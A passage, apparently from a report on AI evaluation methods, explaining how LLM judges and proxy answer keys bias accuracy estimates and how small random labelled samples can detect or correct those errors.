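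Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models deserve higher marks and are also more similar to a capable judge, which could explain much of this correlation. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, and significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Multiple-choice accuracy may not fully measure how well a model answers without options, so part of the remaining correlation could still reflect real differences in quality.

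The accounting identity explains why a similar model makes a biased answer key. Suppose judge B marks model A's answer as right whenever B would have given the same answer. The estimated accuracy is then their agreement rate:

$$1 - \text{Dis}(A,B) = (1-e_A) + (s + w - e_B)$$

The first bracket is A's true accuracy and the second is the bias. The bias grows with $s$ and $w$, so a model scores higher when it shares the judge's errors. For the pair in the worked example, sharing errors adds about 16 points compared with a judge whose errors are unrelated to the model's. Real judges are more lenient than this rule, as the 71% for Qwen2.5-7B shows, but they can favour models that resemble them for the same reason.

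A judge that is too different from the model causes the opposite problem. Du, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*, used GPT-4's answers to score models that extract key phrases from customer comments. On English text, one of these models, XLM-RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.71 against human labels but 0.39 against GPT-4's answers. It was trained on human labels, so it probably followed the annotators' conventions more closely than GPT-4 did. Across eight combinations of model and language, the scores based on GPT-4's answers differed from those based on human labels by about 16 points on average.

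Agreement between retrained copies of XLM-RoBERTa did much better. Du and colleagues trained four copies per language with different seeds. They fitted a line between agreement and F1 on nine labelled languages and used it to predict F1 in the tenth, with an average error of about 2.5 points. But the line can fail in a new language. For a fine-tuned GPT-3, they predicted an F1 of 0.45 in Japanese, and the true value was 0.16.

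### Checking the proxy with a small labelled sample

A few hundred labels are enough to catch errors of this size. If a team labels 300 randomly chosen inputs and a model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. That is much smaller than the errors of 10 to 16 points that several of these proxies produced.

The team can also use the labels to correct the proxy instead of replacing it. They apply the proxy to all the unlabelled data, calculate how much it overstates accuracy on the labelled sample, and subtract that amount. How much this helps depends on how often the proxy misjudges individual answers. If it misjudges 5% of them, the margin of error with 300 labels falls from 4.5 to about 2.5 percentage points, assuming there is plenty of unlabelled data.

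A proxy can have almost the right average and still not improve the estimate. In the worked example, using model B's answers as the key for model A puts A's accuracy at 81% instead of the true 80%. But this marks 90 wrong answers as right and 80 right answers as wrong, so 17% of the questions are scored incorrectly. Correcting the estimate with 300 labels leaves a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, slightly larger than the margin from the labels alone.

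The team can decide whether to trust single answers by labelling a random sample of those the proxy would accept. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. A sample of 60 consistent GPQA answers from GPT-4.1 would have contained about 29 errors. Labelling only the inputs on which models disagree misses every error on which they agree.

The people who label the sample also need to be able to give answers that the models could not. In the Nepali study, labelling 30 comments would have been enough to expose the problem, since the chance that none of them belonged to the 39% without a view on migration is less than one in a million. But if the native speakers had faced the same forced choice as the models, no number of labels would have revealed it. The check also applies only to the kind of data sampled, so a new language or changed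 instructions require a new sample.
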